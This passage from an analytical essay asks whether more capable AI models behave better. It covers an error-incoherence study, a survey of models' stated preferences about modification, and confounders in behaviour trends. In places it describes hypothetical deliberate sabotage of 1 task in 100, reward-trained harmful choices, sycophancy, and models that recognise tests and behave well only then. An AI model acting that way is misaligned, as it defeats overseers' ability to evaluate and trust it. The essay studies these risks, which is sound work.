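| Bias² | 9 | 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Total error | 10 | 2 |
| Error-incoherence | 10% | 50% |

The larger model is five times as incoherent by this measure because it has lost most of its bias, but its orders vary no more than the small model's. Error-incoherence can therefore rise without a model becoming more erratic.

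Hägele and colleagues tested three commercial models from 2025 and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on answer probabilities. In every setting, errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Longer attempts were also more incoherent than shorter attempts at the same question, although about as many were correct, so the fact that hard questions take longer doesn't fully explain the pattern.

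The effect of size depended on the experiment. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to take many steps without drifting.

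Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. They make an important exception for mistaken rewards, which their models had little chance to learn from because the tasks had clear right answers. With a mistaken reward, a capable model's error may be almost all bias, because it makes the same harmful choice every time, like the car that Pan and colleagues trained to stop on the slip road.

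A high incoherence score doesn't rule out a bad goal either, because a model that waited for rare opportunities to cause harm would look like one that made occasional random mistakes. For example, a model might deliberately sabotage 1 task in 100 and do the other 99 perfectly. If sabotage counts as 1 and good work as 0, the average is 0.01. Bias² is then 0.0001 and variance is 0.0099, so 99% of the error counts as incoherent.

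### Whether models say they want to be aligned

If capability brought good values, we might expect capable models from different companies to want much the same things. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* tested this with 22 leading models of late 2025 from five companies. It asked each model how much it would want to be modified to have more or less of 173 traits, such as honesty, deceptiveness and intelligence, on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly want). The essay's author had scored each trait for how aligned it was. A correlation of 1 between a model's answers and these scores would mean that the model consistently wanted to become more aligned, and 0 would mean that it didn't care.

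Every model opposed becoming more deceptive, harmful or power-seeking. On other traits they differed widely, and newer models were not consistently more positive about alignment than older ones from the same company:

| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 0.62 | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.72 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.59 | Gemini 3 Pro: 0.67 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 0.69 | GPT-5.1: 0.58 |
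| xAI | Grok 4: 0.27 | Grok 4.1: 0.04 |

GPT-5-Mini, a smaller model than GPT-5, had the highest correlation, 0.73. Some of the correlation comes from models merely favouring pleasant words. Correcting for this reduced the correlation by 31% to 77% for most models and made it negative for the Grok models. The essay concludes that developers can achieve alignment, but that models don't tend towards it by themselves.

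The differences between companies support that conclusion, but the scores count obedience and docility as aligned and independence as misaligned, which not everyone would accept. Developers also train models to give answers that people approve of. GPT-4o answered that it opposed becoming more manipulative or sycophantic, although users had widely criticised it for being both. The survey is therefore better evidence of which answers each company's training encourages than of how its models will act.

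### Why the trends don't show the cause

Even a clear trend in behaviour wouldn't show that capability had caused it, because developers change other things at the same time. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, tightened security, strengthened its alignment training and raised the standards models had to meet. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading developer delaying a model specifically because of hacking concerns. GPT-6 Astra then behaved better than Sol, but it had been trained differently as well as being more capable. If a developer makes a bigger effort with each more dangerous model, behaviour could improve steadily even if capability by itself made it worse.

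Companies also choose which models the public sees. Suppose a company develops four models a year, which misbehave in 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of tasks. In the first year it releases all four, and their average rate is 2.5%. In the second year it develops four models with the same rates but releases only the best two, and the average falls to 1.5%. Released models now misbehave 40% less often, although the company has become no better at making them. Releasing only the better-behaved models is how domestication should work, and it protects users, but it hides what training tends to produce. GPT-6.1 Astra is useful evidence partly because the public heard about a model that failed.

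Capable models may also recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whose written reasoning mentioned the possibility that they were being tested. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 10% of tasks and never recognises a test. A newer model misbehaves just as often in real work, but it recognises 60% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, so its measured rate is only 4%. Apollo Research expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test, so a model that never mentions being tested may still have recognised it.

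Other influences make capable models look worse. They are given longer tasks and wider access, they face harder tests, and they may learn to exploit flaws that a weaker model would never find. If they learn to cheat in training and the bad behaviour spreads to other tasks, the cause is both their capability and a flawed reward.

The Qwen3 comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of capability, because the models share a design and differ mainly in size, but it measured mistakes rather than harmful conduct. For a better answer, a developer would have to train models of several sizes on the same data, with the same rewards and safety training, and publish how all of them behaved, including the ones it decided not to release.
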